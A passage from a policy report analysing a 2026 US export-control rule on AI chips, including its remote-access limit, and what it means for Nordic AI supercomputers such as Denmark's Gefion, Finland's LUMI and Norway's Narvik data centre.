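| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Second | Special approval for named companies |
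| China | Licence | Third | Yes |

The UAE has its own row because BIS moved it into group A:5 in July 2026 but limited its AI chip access to approved entities, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

Iceland and the Baltic states gained most from the repeal, which puts them back on equal terms with Denmark. Danish buyers also gained a little, since they no longer have to certify how they will use their chips. A buyer in any of these countries can order 100,000 H100s without US government approval, provided that it has no Chinese parent company and does not plan to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

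Southeast Asian buyers are worse off than in 2023, and small buyers there are also worse off than under the diffusion rule. A university in Kuala Lumpur could have bought 100 H100s without a licence under the October 2023 rule, and could have used the exception for small orders under the diffusion rule. BIS has since removed the exceptions tied to the diffusion rule's tiers, apparently including this one, so the university would now need a licence.

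Large buyers in the region face a different trade-off. BIS has not set a national quota, so Malaysia could in principle receive more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed. But Malaysian companies no longer have a published limit under which they can expect approval, and they can't apply to become approved national companies anymore.

The exemption for American buyers does not cover companies from allied states. If a Danish cloud company wants to put 2,000 H100s in a Singapore data centre, its supplier needs a licence, though it would not need one if the chips were going to Copenhagen. Microsoft or Google could send the same chips to Singapore and only have to file the reports. Under the diffusion rule, the Danish company could at least have applied for approval as a global cloud company.

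American buyers do not get this exemption in the Gulf. An American cloud company therefore needs a licence to send H100s to its own data centre in Riyadh but not to one in Johor, Malaysia.

Licence requirements still do not follow US alliances. Buyers in Thailand, a treaty ally, and Brazil, a "major non-NATO ally", now need licences.

### The limit on remote access

Until November, BIS treated computing power rented over a network differently from a shipment of chips. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing such power was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

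BIS has not fully reversed that advice. It still controls the chips and not the rental itself, but it now considers what the chips are for. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company from an embargoed country or Macau. BIS applies the same ownership test here as to purchases. Its regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask.

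The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", including those in Oslo and Johor, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a control on data centres in embargoed countries.

The threshold is 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which puts the limit at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the price CSIS estimated for H100s, these would cost about $19 million. For newer chips, the limit is about 330 of Nvidia's B200s or 200 of its GB300s, so three racks of 72 GB300s would exceed it.

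A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of AI developers. Even at its theoretical peak, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for a very large model. But BIS says it wants to prevent access to computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work over a network. A Norwegian operator might rent 500 H100s in Narvik and 500 in Oslo to the same Beijing company. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. A customer could apparently avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

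The control also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after its chips arrived, and that customer's use exceeds the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. The Norwegian operator would then have to apply to BIS about machines it had bought without a licence and that had never left Norway. An operator also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into foreign-made servers. BIS often disregards American parts below a certain share of a foreign product's value, but Morrison Foerster notes that it makes no such allowance here.

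Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". New shipments to the five named countries have needed a licence since the rule took effect, although BIS gave some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos to show on a social media app. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Malaysian data centre can still run a Chinese company's recommendation software on any number of chips, as long as it uses them for nothing else and the required reports are filed. The exception will probably be hard to police, because the same chips can run a recommender one day and train a language model the next.

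### Chip designers in the named countries

BIS also tightened its checks on chip manufacturing orders. Contract manufacturers and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or the manufacturer has particular evidence that it is not. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country whose buyers need a licence for AI chips.

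The change may make it harder for a Singaporean start-up that designs its own processor to have the chip made in Taiwan, even if the start-up never buys anything from Nvidia. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The change affects more than Chinese firms, and makes it harder for a country such as Singapore to reduce its dependence on American chips by designing its own.

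### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the remote-access control a logical extension of existing controls. It says that rented computing power could help China and other embargoed countries develop weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in similar terms in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

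This is the strongest part of BIS's case. It makes little sense to bar a company from buying chips and then let it rent 10,000 of them. The control also applies in every country, so it does not single out one group of allies.

BIS gives much less support for its choice of countries. It says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the rule does not give the evidence for each one. The article also raises the possibility that better enforcement of the older controls would have achieved as much as new licences. Critics could have said the same of the first tier in January 2025.

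Some outside evidence supports the list. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that smuggling would move on from Southeast Asia, which might explain why Brazil is on the list, although BIS has not said so. A weakness of the new approach is that smugglers can move to a country BIS has not yet named, and BIS can add that country only after it notices the problem.

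Others object to how the government made the rule. Johnson reports that it took effect without the usual public comment beforehand, and that the Commerce Department cited a 2018 export control law as its authority. The affected countries and companies can comment only now that the rule is in force.

The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements "contestable". These concern the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Operators have good reason to contest the statements, since BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export. The firm suggests that companies use the comment period to question the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

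BIS has also warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This goes further than the diffusion rule, which offered a larger quota to governments that gave assurances. The warning also applies to countries that need no licences today, so a government in Tallinn or Reykjavik now has a reason to know who rents AI chips on its territory.

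## Denmark and the Gefion supercomputer

Danish buyers have never needed a US licence for an ordinary purchase of AI chips, even under the January 2025 rule that put Iceland and the Baltic states in the second tier. Unlike many small states, Denmark also has a domestic company that owns and runs a large AI supercomputer. The machine, Gefion, opened in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips.

Denmark bought Gefion before the tiers existed, so its size roughly indicates how valuable first-tier status was. Since then, President Trump's demand for Greenland has made Danish ministers more worried about relying on American technology, and Gefion is part of their response.

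### How Denmark came to own Gefion

Most of the money came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charitable foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2024 the foundation and the state-owned Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO) set up the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI) to own and run the machine. According to the foundation's *Denmark's first AI supercomputer is now operational*, the foundation committed about DKK 600 million towards the initial costs. EIFO added DKK 100 million and took 15 per cent of the company.

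The total comes to roughly $98 million at the exchange rate in The Next Platform's *The Great Danes Get A Supercomputer For AI And Maybe HPC*, about 14 US cents to the krone. The chips would have cost about $38 million at CSIS's estimated price for an H100. The rest presumably paid for networking, storage, installation and some of the running costs.

The foundation pursued the project because, after consulting people across the country, it had concluded that Danish AI researchers were short of computing power. Nvidia sold the chips, and the foundation also planned for the company's specialists to work with Danish researchers on selected projects. Bache, the project's scientific director at the foundation, described Gefion as a "national AI partnership with NVIDIA" (Bache, 2024). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and King Frederik X switched the machine on together.

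Eviden, part of the French group Atos, assembled and installed the system. The project took six months from announcement to completion. Export controls did not slow it down, because Denmark was in Country Group A:5 and the supplier needed no licence.

Gefion ranked 34th on the November 2025 TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers. The ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for physics than for AI, and the operators of many of the largest AI clusters do not take part.

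### Who gets time on it

DCAI began with a pilot phase, for which it received more than 50 proposals in three weeks and picked six. The six came from the University of Copenhagen, the Technical University of Denmark, the Danish Meteorological Institute and two start-ups, and ranged from a model of genomic data to an AI "care companion" trained on video. The Meteorological Institute has since built a weather model on Gefion that produces a forecast in a few minutes, according to doi.dk's *Companies and researchers now have access to Danish AI supercomputer* (2026).

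Gefion is now a commercial service. Customers pay by the GPU, and researchers do not have to apply to DCAI or wait for approval. Many academics had never budgeted for computing time, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for some of it. Its *Grants for access to the Gefion AI Supercomputer* (2025) offered DKK 50 million in vouchers, which researchers had to use within six months. The foundation has awarded 37 vouchers to researchers at six universities and four hospitals, for work on subjects such as vaccines, protein engineering and ecology.

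The vouchers could pay for a large share of Gefion's computing time. Its 1,528 chips can supply about 6.7 million GPU-hours in six months. DCAI told researchers to budget at market rates until it had set its own prices. At DKK 20 an hour, the vouchers would have bought 2.5 million hours, a little over a third of the six-month total.

Companies and public bodies also use Gefion. Novo Nordisk signed a multi-year agreement to use it for drug discovery (DCAI, *Novo Nordisk selects Gefion AI Supercomputer to advance drug discovery*). The Danish IT company Netcompany runs an AI platform for public authorities on it, and the telecoms company TDC Erhverv offers access to Danish businesses and authorities. Gefion also has users in defence.

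Several of these customers have close ties to the owners. The foundation gives researchers money to buy computing time from a company it majority-owns, and it also controls Novo Nordisk. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much demand Gefion would have had without these ties.

Besides Gefion, Danish researchers can apply for time on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. Denmark has another AI supercomputer in Sønderborg, whose waste heat goes into the local heating system, according to Danfoss' *Denmark launches energy efficient AI supercomputer*.

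### How full it is and how it has grown

DCAI enlarged Gefion in 2026. The new cluster has 16 servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips each, 128 in total, according to *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* (2026), an article in the Danish IT magazine Computerworld. DCAI intends the cluster for generative AI and large open models.

Gefion has fewer than 1,700 AI chips, while CSIS expected American companies and laboratories to have installed millions in the United States by the end of 2025. Computerworld therefore cannot be right that Gefion is on a par with several of the big American AI companies.

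Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (October 2026) reported that DCAI was spending another DKK 250 million on hardware. Some of that money may be for the B300s.

A larger deal followed on 10 November, when Netcompany agreed to put DKK 325 million into DCAI as part of a round of about DKK 500 million, according to EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026). EIFO planned to add DKK 150 million. The foundation did not disclose its contribution, but the published figures imply about DKK 20 million. The partners expected the deal to close the same day, leaving the foundation with 52.6 per cent of DCAI, and EIFO and Netcompany with 23.7 per cent each.

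The Danish state supplied less than a third of the €67M invested in DCAI, the company that operates Gefion, although Tech.eu's headline was *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026). Netcompany is a large customer of DCAI and also plans to supply the software that manages access to Gefion.

DCAI's chair, Nana Bule, said that Gefion was approaching full capacity. EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, expected Danish demand for AI computing to grow at least sixfold within five years. Both had an interest in reporting strong demand, since they were announcing new investment that day. The partners also said that demand was moving from training models to running them, and a machine that runs models for public authorities has to be available all the time.

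### What a place in the first tier was worth

Gefion's computing power in the units that BIS uses is:

1,528 × 15,800 ≈ 24.1 million TPP

The Next Platform's figures give the same result. It puts the machine's peak without the sparsity shortcut at 1.51 exaflops on 16-bit numbers, or 1.51 million trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives about 24.2 million.

The diffusion rule's exception for small orders allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year. Gefion would have used 90 per cent of that and left room for about 170 more H100s. If BIS had put Denmark in the second tier, DCAI could still have bought the whole machine in one year without a licence.

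| Machine or limit | TPP | In H100s | Compared with Gefion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access limit, November 2026 rule | 12 million | about 760 | half |
| Gefion in 2024 | 24 million | 1,528 | 1 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 1.1 times |
| Gefion with 128 B300s | up to 32 million | up to about 2,000 | 1.3 times |
| Planned mid-sized EU "gigafactory" | about 340 million | about 21,000 | 14 times |
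| Second-tier country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | 33 times |

The row for the enlarged Gefion is based on the assumption that a B300 has at most the TPP of Nvidia's GB300, which belongs to the same generation. The enlarged machine exceeds the small-order limit, but the limit applied to each year's purchases, and DCAI bought the two sets of chips about two years apart.

Second-tier status might have forced the parties to arrange the Gefion sale differently, because the exception required the chips to come directly from the exporter and Eviden delivered the system. DCAI and Novo Nordisk would probably also have shared one allowance, since the foundation is the ultimate parent of both, and the drug company would then have had almost nothing left for its own cluster that year.

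Growth would not have been a serious problem either. If DCAI had to expand Gefion to six times its original size over five years to keep up with Lundquist's forecast, it would need to add about 24 million TPP a year, which is just within the exception.

Denmark's place in the first tier was therefore worth very little to Gefion in 2025. It would have begun to matter only when one buyer wanted more than about 1,700 H100s in a year. Even then, BIS would have presumed approval for a country outside the tier, so buyers there would mostly have faced delay and uncertainty. The quota would have seriously obstructed only projects ten or twenty times Gefion's size. A mid-sized gigafactory would have used about 43 per cent of it.

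The difference might have affected American cloud companies sooner than Danish ones, because the rule capped the share of their chips that American companies could place in any second-tier country. The first tier's condition on training very large models would have been easy for DCAI to accept, because Gefion would need about two years at its theoretical 16-bit peak to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

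The limit on remote access now affects Gefion most directly. DCAI would need a US licence to rent about half of the original machine to a company with a Chinese parent, even though it bought the chips without one. DCAI advertises Gefion as open to everyone, and since May 2026 customers abroad have been able to reach it through a network platform that spans more than 600 sites. The customers named above are all Danish, but DCAI now has to know who owns each large customer.

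### Danish ground, American chips

DCAI's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale* says all data and workloads on Gefion stay "under Danish sovereignty". Whether that is accurate depends on the level of compute sovereignty being considered.

| Level | Who controls it | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Gefion stands in Denmark | Danish |
| Building | Digital Realty, the landlord | American |
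| Operator | DCAI | Danish |
| Owners of the operator | Novo Nordisk Foundation, EIFO, Netcompany | Danish |
| AI chips and network | Nvidia | American |
| Other processors | Intel | American |
| Operating system | Red Hat | American |

Denmark is in a strong position on where Gefion is and who operates it. A Danish company decides who may use it and at what price, and no foreign shareholder can overrule the company because the foundation holds a majority stake.

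Gefion's landlord, Digital Realty, is a data-centre company with headquarters in Texas. The site's exact address is secret, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang inaugurates DCAI's Danish supercomputer Gefion* places it in Copenhagen. A landlord that supplies the building, electricity and cooling normally has no access to what its tenants store, so the CLOUD Act is probably a much smaller risk than it would be if Microsoft or Amazon ran the machine. But DCAI still relies on an American company for power and physical access, and customers abroad reach Gefion through Digital Realty's platform.

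Pernille Hoffmann, who runs Digital Realty's Nordic business, told the Danish news agency Ritzau that customers who do not want their data to leave the country can use Gefion, and data on Gefion does stay in Denmark.

Denmark has almost no control over Nvidia, which designed Gefion's AI chips and supplies much of the software that makes them useful, including its own packages for drug discovery and quantum simulation. Nvidia promotes Gefion as "sovereign" in *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges*, a description that makes sense only if sovereignty means owning and housing the machine. The 2026 expansion did not give Denmark more control, because DCAI bought more Nvidia chips.

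### The Greenland dispute

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. On 7 January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out military or economic pressure to gain control of it. Six days later the outgoing Biden administration published the diffusion rule, which placed Denmark in the first tier.

The dispute escalated again a year later, in January 2026, when Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with extra tariffs over Greenland. He dropped the threat within days. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service had warned in December 2025 that the United States was using its economic power to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies.

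The US government did not use chip exports as leverage in the dispute, and the November 2026 rule made chips slightly easier for Danes to buy. But the dispute changed how Danes saw the risk of export controls. The controls had seemed to be a problem for countries under suspicion, and now the government that wrote them was pressuring Denmark.

The first public reactions concerned office software rather than chips. In June 2025 the ministry for digital affairs announced it would start replacing Microsoft's office programs with LibreOffice, a free alternative. Copenhagen and Aarhus, the two largest cities, also announced plans to reduce their use of Microsoft. A public body can switch to a free word processor in a few months, but an H100 has no free alternative and cannot be replaced that quickly.

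### What ministers promised and what the state has paid for

In July 2026, Christina Egelund, the minister for research, education and digitalisation, called Denmark's position on AI untenable because it depended far too much on countries outside the EU. According to B.T.'s *Danmark vil købe AI-regnekraft for op til 750 millioner* (2026), the government said it was ready to spend up to DKK 750 million over five years on computing time at the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training advanced models.

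This sum is larger than Gefion's original budget, but Denmark has only pledged it so far. The government told the European Commission how much capacity it was prepared to buy. When B.T. reported the pledge, nobody had yet decided which companies would build the gigafactories, where they would stand or which member states could buy from each one. Private consortia will own and run the gigafactories. Denmark asked for a share in a mid-sized one, which would start with about 14 times Gefion's computing power.

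The money for Gefion is more concrete. The business minister, Martin Lidegaard, called the November deal an investment in Europe's "digital sovereignty" and competitiveness when he announced it, as quoted in B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026). The state is contributing DKK 150 million, which brings its total investment in DCAI to about DKK 250 million, a third of what it has offered for the gigafactories. B.T. also linked the deal to the government's 2026 coalition agreement, which aims to make Denmark a leader in developing AI and using it responsibly.

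Both policies strengthen Denmark or the EU as owner and operator, but neither would change who makes the chips. Egelund wants European infrastructure that works under European rules, and a gigafactory can provide that even if it runs entirely on Nvidia hardware. It would reduce Danish dependence on American cloud companies, where the risk to data is greatest, but not on American chips.

### Whether the dependence is tolerable

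There is a reasonable case for accepting dependence on American chips. Export controls mainly restrict new sales, so if BIS added Denmark to its list, the chips in Gefion would keep working and DCAI could go on serving universities, hospitals and public authorities. Owning the machine protects against the most sudden kind of cut-off, in which a foreign cloud provider withdraws and a Danish customer's work stops the same day.

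The alternatives are also poor. No European company sells a similar AI chip on a comparable scale, and using Huawei's chips could break US law. If Denmark had waited for a European supplier, its researchers would have been without Gefion since 2024. Brookings recommends spreading such dependencies rather than trying to remove them, and Denmark is roughly doing that by using time on other European supercomputers as well as its own.

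American restraint is also evidence. Washington threatened Denmark with tariffs at the height of the dispute but did not restrict its access to chips. Restricting chip exports to a NATO member would hurt Nvidia's sales and alarm other European buyers.

That last argument is weaker than it looks because it rests on a record of less than two years. The Secretary of Commerce can now add Denmark to the list without an act of Congress, and the threat of a licence requirement alone might influence a negotiation.

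Keeping Gefion running also becomes less valuable as its chips age. The 128 B300s that DCAI installed in 2026 provide close to a third of the computing power of the 1,528 H100s it bought two years earlier. If demand grows as EIFO expects and Gefion cannot get new chips, it would still be running in 2031 but could meet at most a sixth of Denmark's needs, even if it met all of them today. The rest would have to come from American cloud companies or from other European machines, which mostly depend on the same American suppliers. Danish policy therefore protects the country reasonably well in a short dispute with Washington but poorly in a long one.

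## Finland, Sweden, Norway and Iceland

Gefion was small enough that Denmark could have bought it whether the country was in the first or the second tier. Two other Nordic projects are much larger: a European supercomputer in Finland that the EU and six countries are funding, and a commercial data centre near Narvik in northern Norway, where Microsoft has agreed to rent tens of thousands of chips. Sweden has several machines about the size of Gefion or somewhat larger. Iceland has no large AI machine and relies on the one in Finland.

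The table converts each machine's computing power into H100s using BIS's TPP measure.

| Machine | Owner | AI chips | In H100s | Main users | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, Finland | EuroHPC and ten countries | 11,912 AMD MI250X | about 4,600 | Researchers, some companies | 2022 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | EuroHPC | AMD MI430X, number not announced | perhaps 46,000 | Start-ups, small companies, researchers | Second half of 2027 |
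| Arrhenius, Sweden | EuroHPC and NAISS | 1,528 Nvidia Grace Hopper | about 1,500 | Researchers | September 2026 |
| Sferical AI, Sweden | Five Swedish-linked companies | 1,152 Nvidia GB300 | about 4,400 | Its owners | Announced in 2025 |
| Olivia, Norway | Sigma2 | about 300 Nvidia Grace Hopper | about 300 | Researchers, public bodies | 2025 |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | about 52,000 Nvidia GB300 and 30,000 Rubin, on order | about 197,000 for the GB300s alone | Microsoft | From 2027 |

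### Finland: a shared machine with AMD chips

The LUMI supercomputer is in Kajaani, in a data centre run by CSC, Finland's publicly owned computing centre for science. Half of its computing time belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. The other half belongs to ten countries, which the University of Tartu lists as Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. Each country's share depends on how much it paid. In Norway, a national committee divides the time among researchers. Companies can use up to 20 per cent of the machine.

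The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied LUMI, and LUMI's published specification lists 11,912 MI250X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. AMD advertises a peak of 383 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for this chip, which gives a TPP of about 6,100. The whole machine therefore has:

11,912 × 6,100 ≈ 73 million TPP

That is three times as much as Gefion had when it opened. Finland's choice of AMD chips reduces its dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government, because their TPP of 6,100 is also above the limit for the strictest US control.

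On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC signed a contract for a successor, LUMI-AI, to open in Kajaani in 2027. EuroHPC is paying half of the €387.8 million, and the six participating countries (Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland) are together paying the other half, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Bull, which the French state bought from Atos in March, is building the machine, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Bull also supplies the connections between the processors, and the Finnish company Nokia is working on the data-centre network. AMD again supplies the AI chips, and IBM provides the storage. AMD's Thomas Zacharia said the machine would strengthen Europe's "sovereign AI capacity", although AMD is a US company.

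In *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, CSC promises ten times LUMI's AI capacity but gives no chip count. If CSC measures capacity on 16-bit numbers, LUMI-AI will have about 730 million TPP, or 92 per cent of a second-tier country's quota under the January 2025 rule.

Finland was in the first tier, but the location of the buyer's headquarters also mattered, and EuroHPC has its seat in Luxembourg, which was in the second tier. The purchase might therefore have faced restrictions, though it is unclear how BIS would have treated an EU body. The question never came up because BIS had stopped enforcing the rule more than a year before EuroHPC signed the contract.

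The main users will be start-ups and smaller companies, though other researchers can apply too. They already get computing time and advice through the LUMI AI Factory, a support service that has run on the existing machine since April 2025 and focuses on manufacturing, health and communications. Finland also gets some local benefits as host, since CSC keeps the specialists who run the machine and plans to feed LUMI-AI's waste heat into Kajaani's district heating network.

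### Sweden: four machines in Linköping

Sweden has gathered its AI computing in the university city of Linköping. Berzelius, the oldest of the current machines, opened at Linköping University in 2021 with Nvidia chips. According to Ruiz's *Swede-sational*, a post on Nvidia's blog, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which belongs to Sweden's best-known industrial family, donated SEK 300 million for it. A foundation also paid for most of Gefion.

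Public money paid for the next machine, Arrhenius. EuroHPC and NAISS, the Swedish national body for academic supercomputing, inaugurated it on 8 September 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). NAISS's *Arrhenius* lists 382 servers with four Nvidia Grace Hopper chips each, for a total of 1,528 AI chips, by coincidence the same number as in the original Gefion. The chips have about the same TPP as H100s. HPE built the system, and one part of it is reserved for sensitive data, which is particularly important for medical research.

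NAISS will also run a machine for Sweden's AI factory, Mimer. EuroHPC ordered it from Bull in April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The machine will combine cloud access with storage for sensitive data. Sweden is a member of the LUMI consortium but is not paying for LUMI-AI, probably because it has Mimer.

Sferical AI is a private company with no obligation to serve the public. It is owned by Wallenberg Investments, the drug company AstraZeneca, the telecoms company Ericsson, the defence company Saab and the bank SEB. Marcus Wallenberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced it in May 2025. Datacenter Forum (2025) reported that it would use 1,152 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

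The owners wanted computing power that their competitors and foreign cloud companies do not control. The defence-industry.eu article *Swedish industry companies launch Sferical AI to drive competitiveness in artificial intelligence* describes the system as "sovereign and secure", qualities a defence company has reason to want. The description is accurate for the site and the operator but, as with Gefion, not for the chips.

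Sferical's order totals about 69 million TPP, more than twice the second tier's yearly limit for small orders. It is the clearest case among Nordic purchases by domestic companies where first-tier status would have saved the buyer from applying to Washington. BIS dropped the rule in the month the project became public, so Sferical did not need that status.

### Norway's public machines

Sigma2, the public company that provides Norway's national research computing, owns Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. Olivia has about 300 Grace Hopper chips, a fifth of the number in Arrhenius.

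Norway has chosen to add computing capacity by buying a share of Finland's LUMI-AI. It is paying €20.4 million for just over 3 per cent of the machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Sigma2 expects that share alone to provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia. On the estimate above, the share would provide about 24 million TPP, roughly as much as Gefion, for less than a quarter of Gefion's original budget. The comparison somewhat favours Norway's choice, because LUMI-AI's chips are three years newer and EuroHPC pays half the cost of the machine.

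Sigma2's managing director, Hildegunn Vada, said that Norway needs computing power that "sits in Europe and follows European rules" to use AI on its own terms. She called this digital sovereignty in practice. This idea of sovereignty is looser than Denmark's, since Norway will own neither the site nor the operator. In a shortage, Norwegian users would depend on an agreement among six countries and the EU, of which Norway is not a member.

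### Narvik: from OpenAI to Microsoft

The largest Nordic project, Stargate Norway, has little to do with Norwegian demand. OpenAI, the London company Nscale and the Norwegian investment group Aker announced the data centre in July 2025, to be built near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle. Reuters' *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners* (2025) described it as a $1 billion facility that would start with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Converge Digest's *Stargate Norway Aims to Lead Europe's AI Infrastructure* explains that the $1 billion covered only the first 20 megawatts of a planned 230, so it would not pay for all 100,000 chips, which the partners intended to install by the end of 2026.

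Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway* reported that OpenAI would be the first customer and that Nscale and Aker would own the site equally. Both arrangements have since changed.

Microsoft signed first, and by October 2025 it had contracted to use about 52,000 GB300 chips at Narvik for several years (Nscale, 2025). In April 2026 it agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips there, for delivery in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) put Microsoft's earlier commitment at $6.2 billion and reported that OpenAI had discussed renting capacity but never reached an agreement.

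OpenAI has not left Norway entirely. A spokesperson told ITPro for *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* that the company would use computing power there through Microsoft. This may be why Norwegian press reports still called OpenAI a customer in September 2026, although any contract it has is with Microsoft.

The joint venture has gone too. In March 2026 the partners folded it into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. As of late 2026, the roles are as follows:

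- Nscale owns and develops the site, with Aker as its largest shareholder.
- The Norwegian contractor Hent is putting up the buildings.
- Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft have formed a company to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.
- Microsoft rents the computing power.

The project is late. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that Hent now has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 megawatts and plans to finish in 2027. Nscale plans to put about 82,000 chips on a 230-megawatt campus, or about 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, the three buildings would hold about 36,000 chips, so Nscale will need more buildings to fill Microsoft's orders.

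By late November 2026, Nscale had not yet installed the processors. Teige (2026), in *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI*, reports that Nvidia keeps considerable say over deliveries to the project. A host country therefore depends on a private company's supply decisions as well as US licensing.

Narvik is also the project for which Norway's first-tier status would have mattered most. Microsoft's order for GB300s alone is about 3.1 billion TPP, four times a second-tier country's quota. Nscale could not have got around the quota by becoming an approved global cloud company, because the limit for one second-tier country was 7 per cent and Narvik accounted for about a quarter of the roughly 200,000 GB300s Nscale had contracted to supply to Microsoft.

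### What Norway gets from each kind of site

Sigma2 can decide who uses Olivia and Norway's share of LUMI-AI in Finland, but not who uses Narvik, which will be more than a hundred times larger than that share. The state has not paid for the chips at Narvik, and it bears less of the risk if AI turns out to need less computing power than Microsoft expects.

Modern Power Systems attributes the choice of location to plentiful hydropower, few local users and too little grid capacity to export the surplus. Northern Norway's power is cheap as a result. Supporters' first argument for the site is that a data centre uses electricity that would otherwise earn very little, and exports computing power over a cable instead.

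The region also expects work and expertise. Jan Jahren, who runs Hent's parent company, Sentia, pointed to jobs, training and orders for suppliers around Narvik. He has an interest in the project, and a finished data centre needs far fewer people than a building site. The agreement with UiT, the university of northern Norway, may last longer. Eidum (2025), in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*, calls it UiT's largest with a private company. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone in the same week.

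The partners also promised to supply waste heat to local industry and to offer surplus capacity to public and private users in the Nordic countries and northern Europe. The second promise has become less valuable as Microsoft's orders have grown. If those orders fill the 230 megawatts, Norwegian users will be able to rent capacity there only through Microsoft, like any other customer, until Nscale expands the campus.

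The main objection concerns the electricity grid. Nscale wants to build a second centre of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, further south in Nordland county. Valle (2026) reported in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that this would be possible only if others dropped out of the queue for power, which was already full. Nscale has also asked the national grid operator, Statnett, for 140 megawatts at another site in Narvik municipality. A centre drawing one gigawatt all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, more than 5 per cent of Norway's output in a normal year.

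Both sides can be right about the power. Narvik had spare electricity when the partners chose it, but a factory or town that now wants a new connection has to compete with data centres for a place in the queue. New large users would also tend to push up the low prices that attracted Nscale, so local households and businesses would pay more.

Nscale's finances are also a risk. The company lost $1.02 billion in six months while preparing to list its shares in New York, and it depends heavily on contracts with Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft has withdrawn as the main customer at Nscale's first British site, because a lack of power had badly delayed it, and has declined an option to expand in Texas. Microsoft has not withdrawn from Narvik,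 where power is the site's main advantage, but it could do so if the Norwegian buildings fall much further behind.

### Chinese customers and Norwegian hosts

The November 2026 rule also creates a problem for commercial hosts, because it limits rentals to a Chinese-owned company to about 200 GB300s, less than half a per cent of Microsoft's first order at Narvik. Microsoft might rent that many to one customer without Nscale knowing the customer's identity. The rule applies to both owners and operators, so Nscale has good reason to ask for an assurance in its contract.

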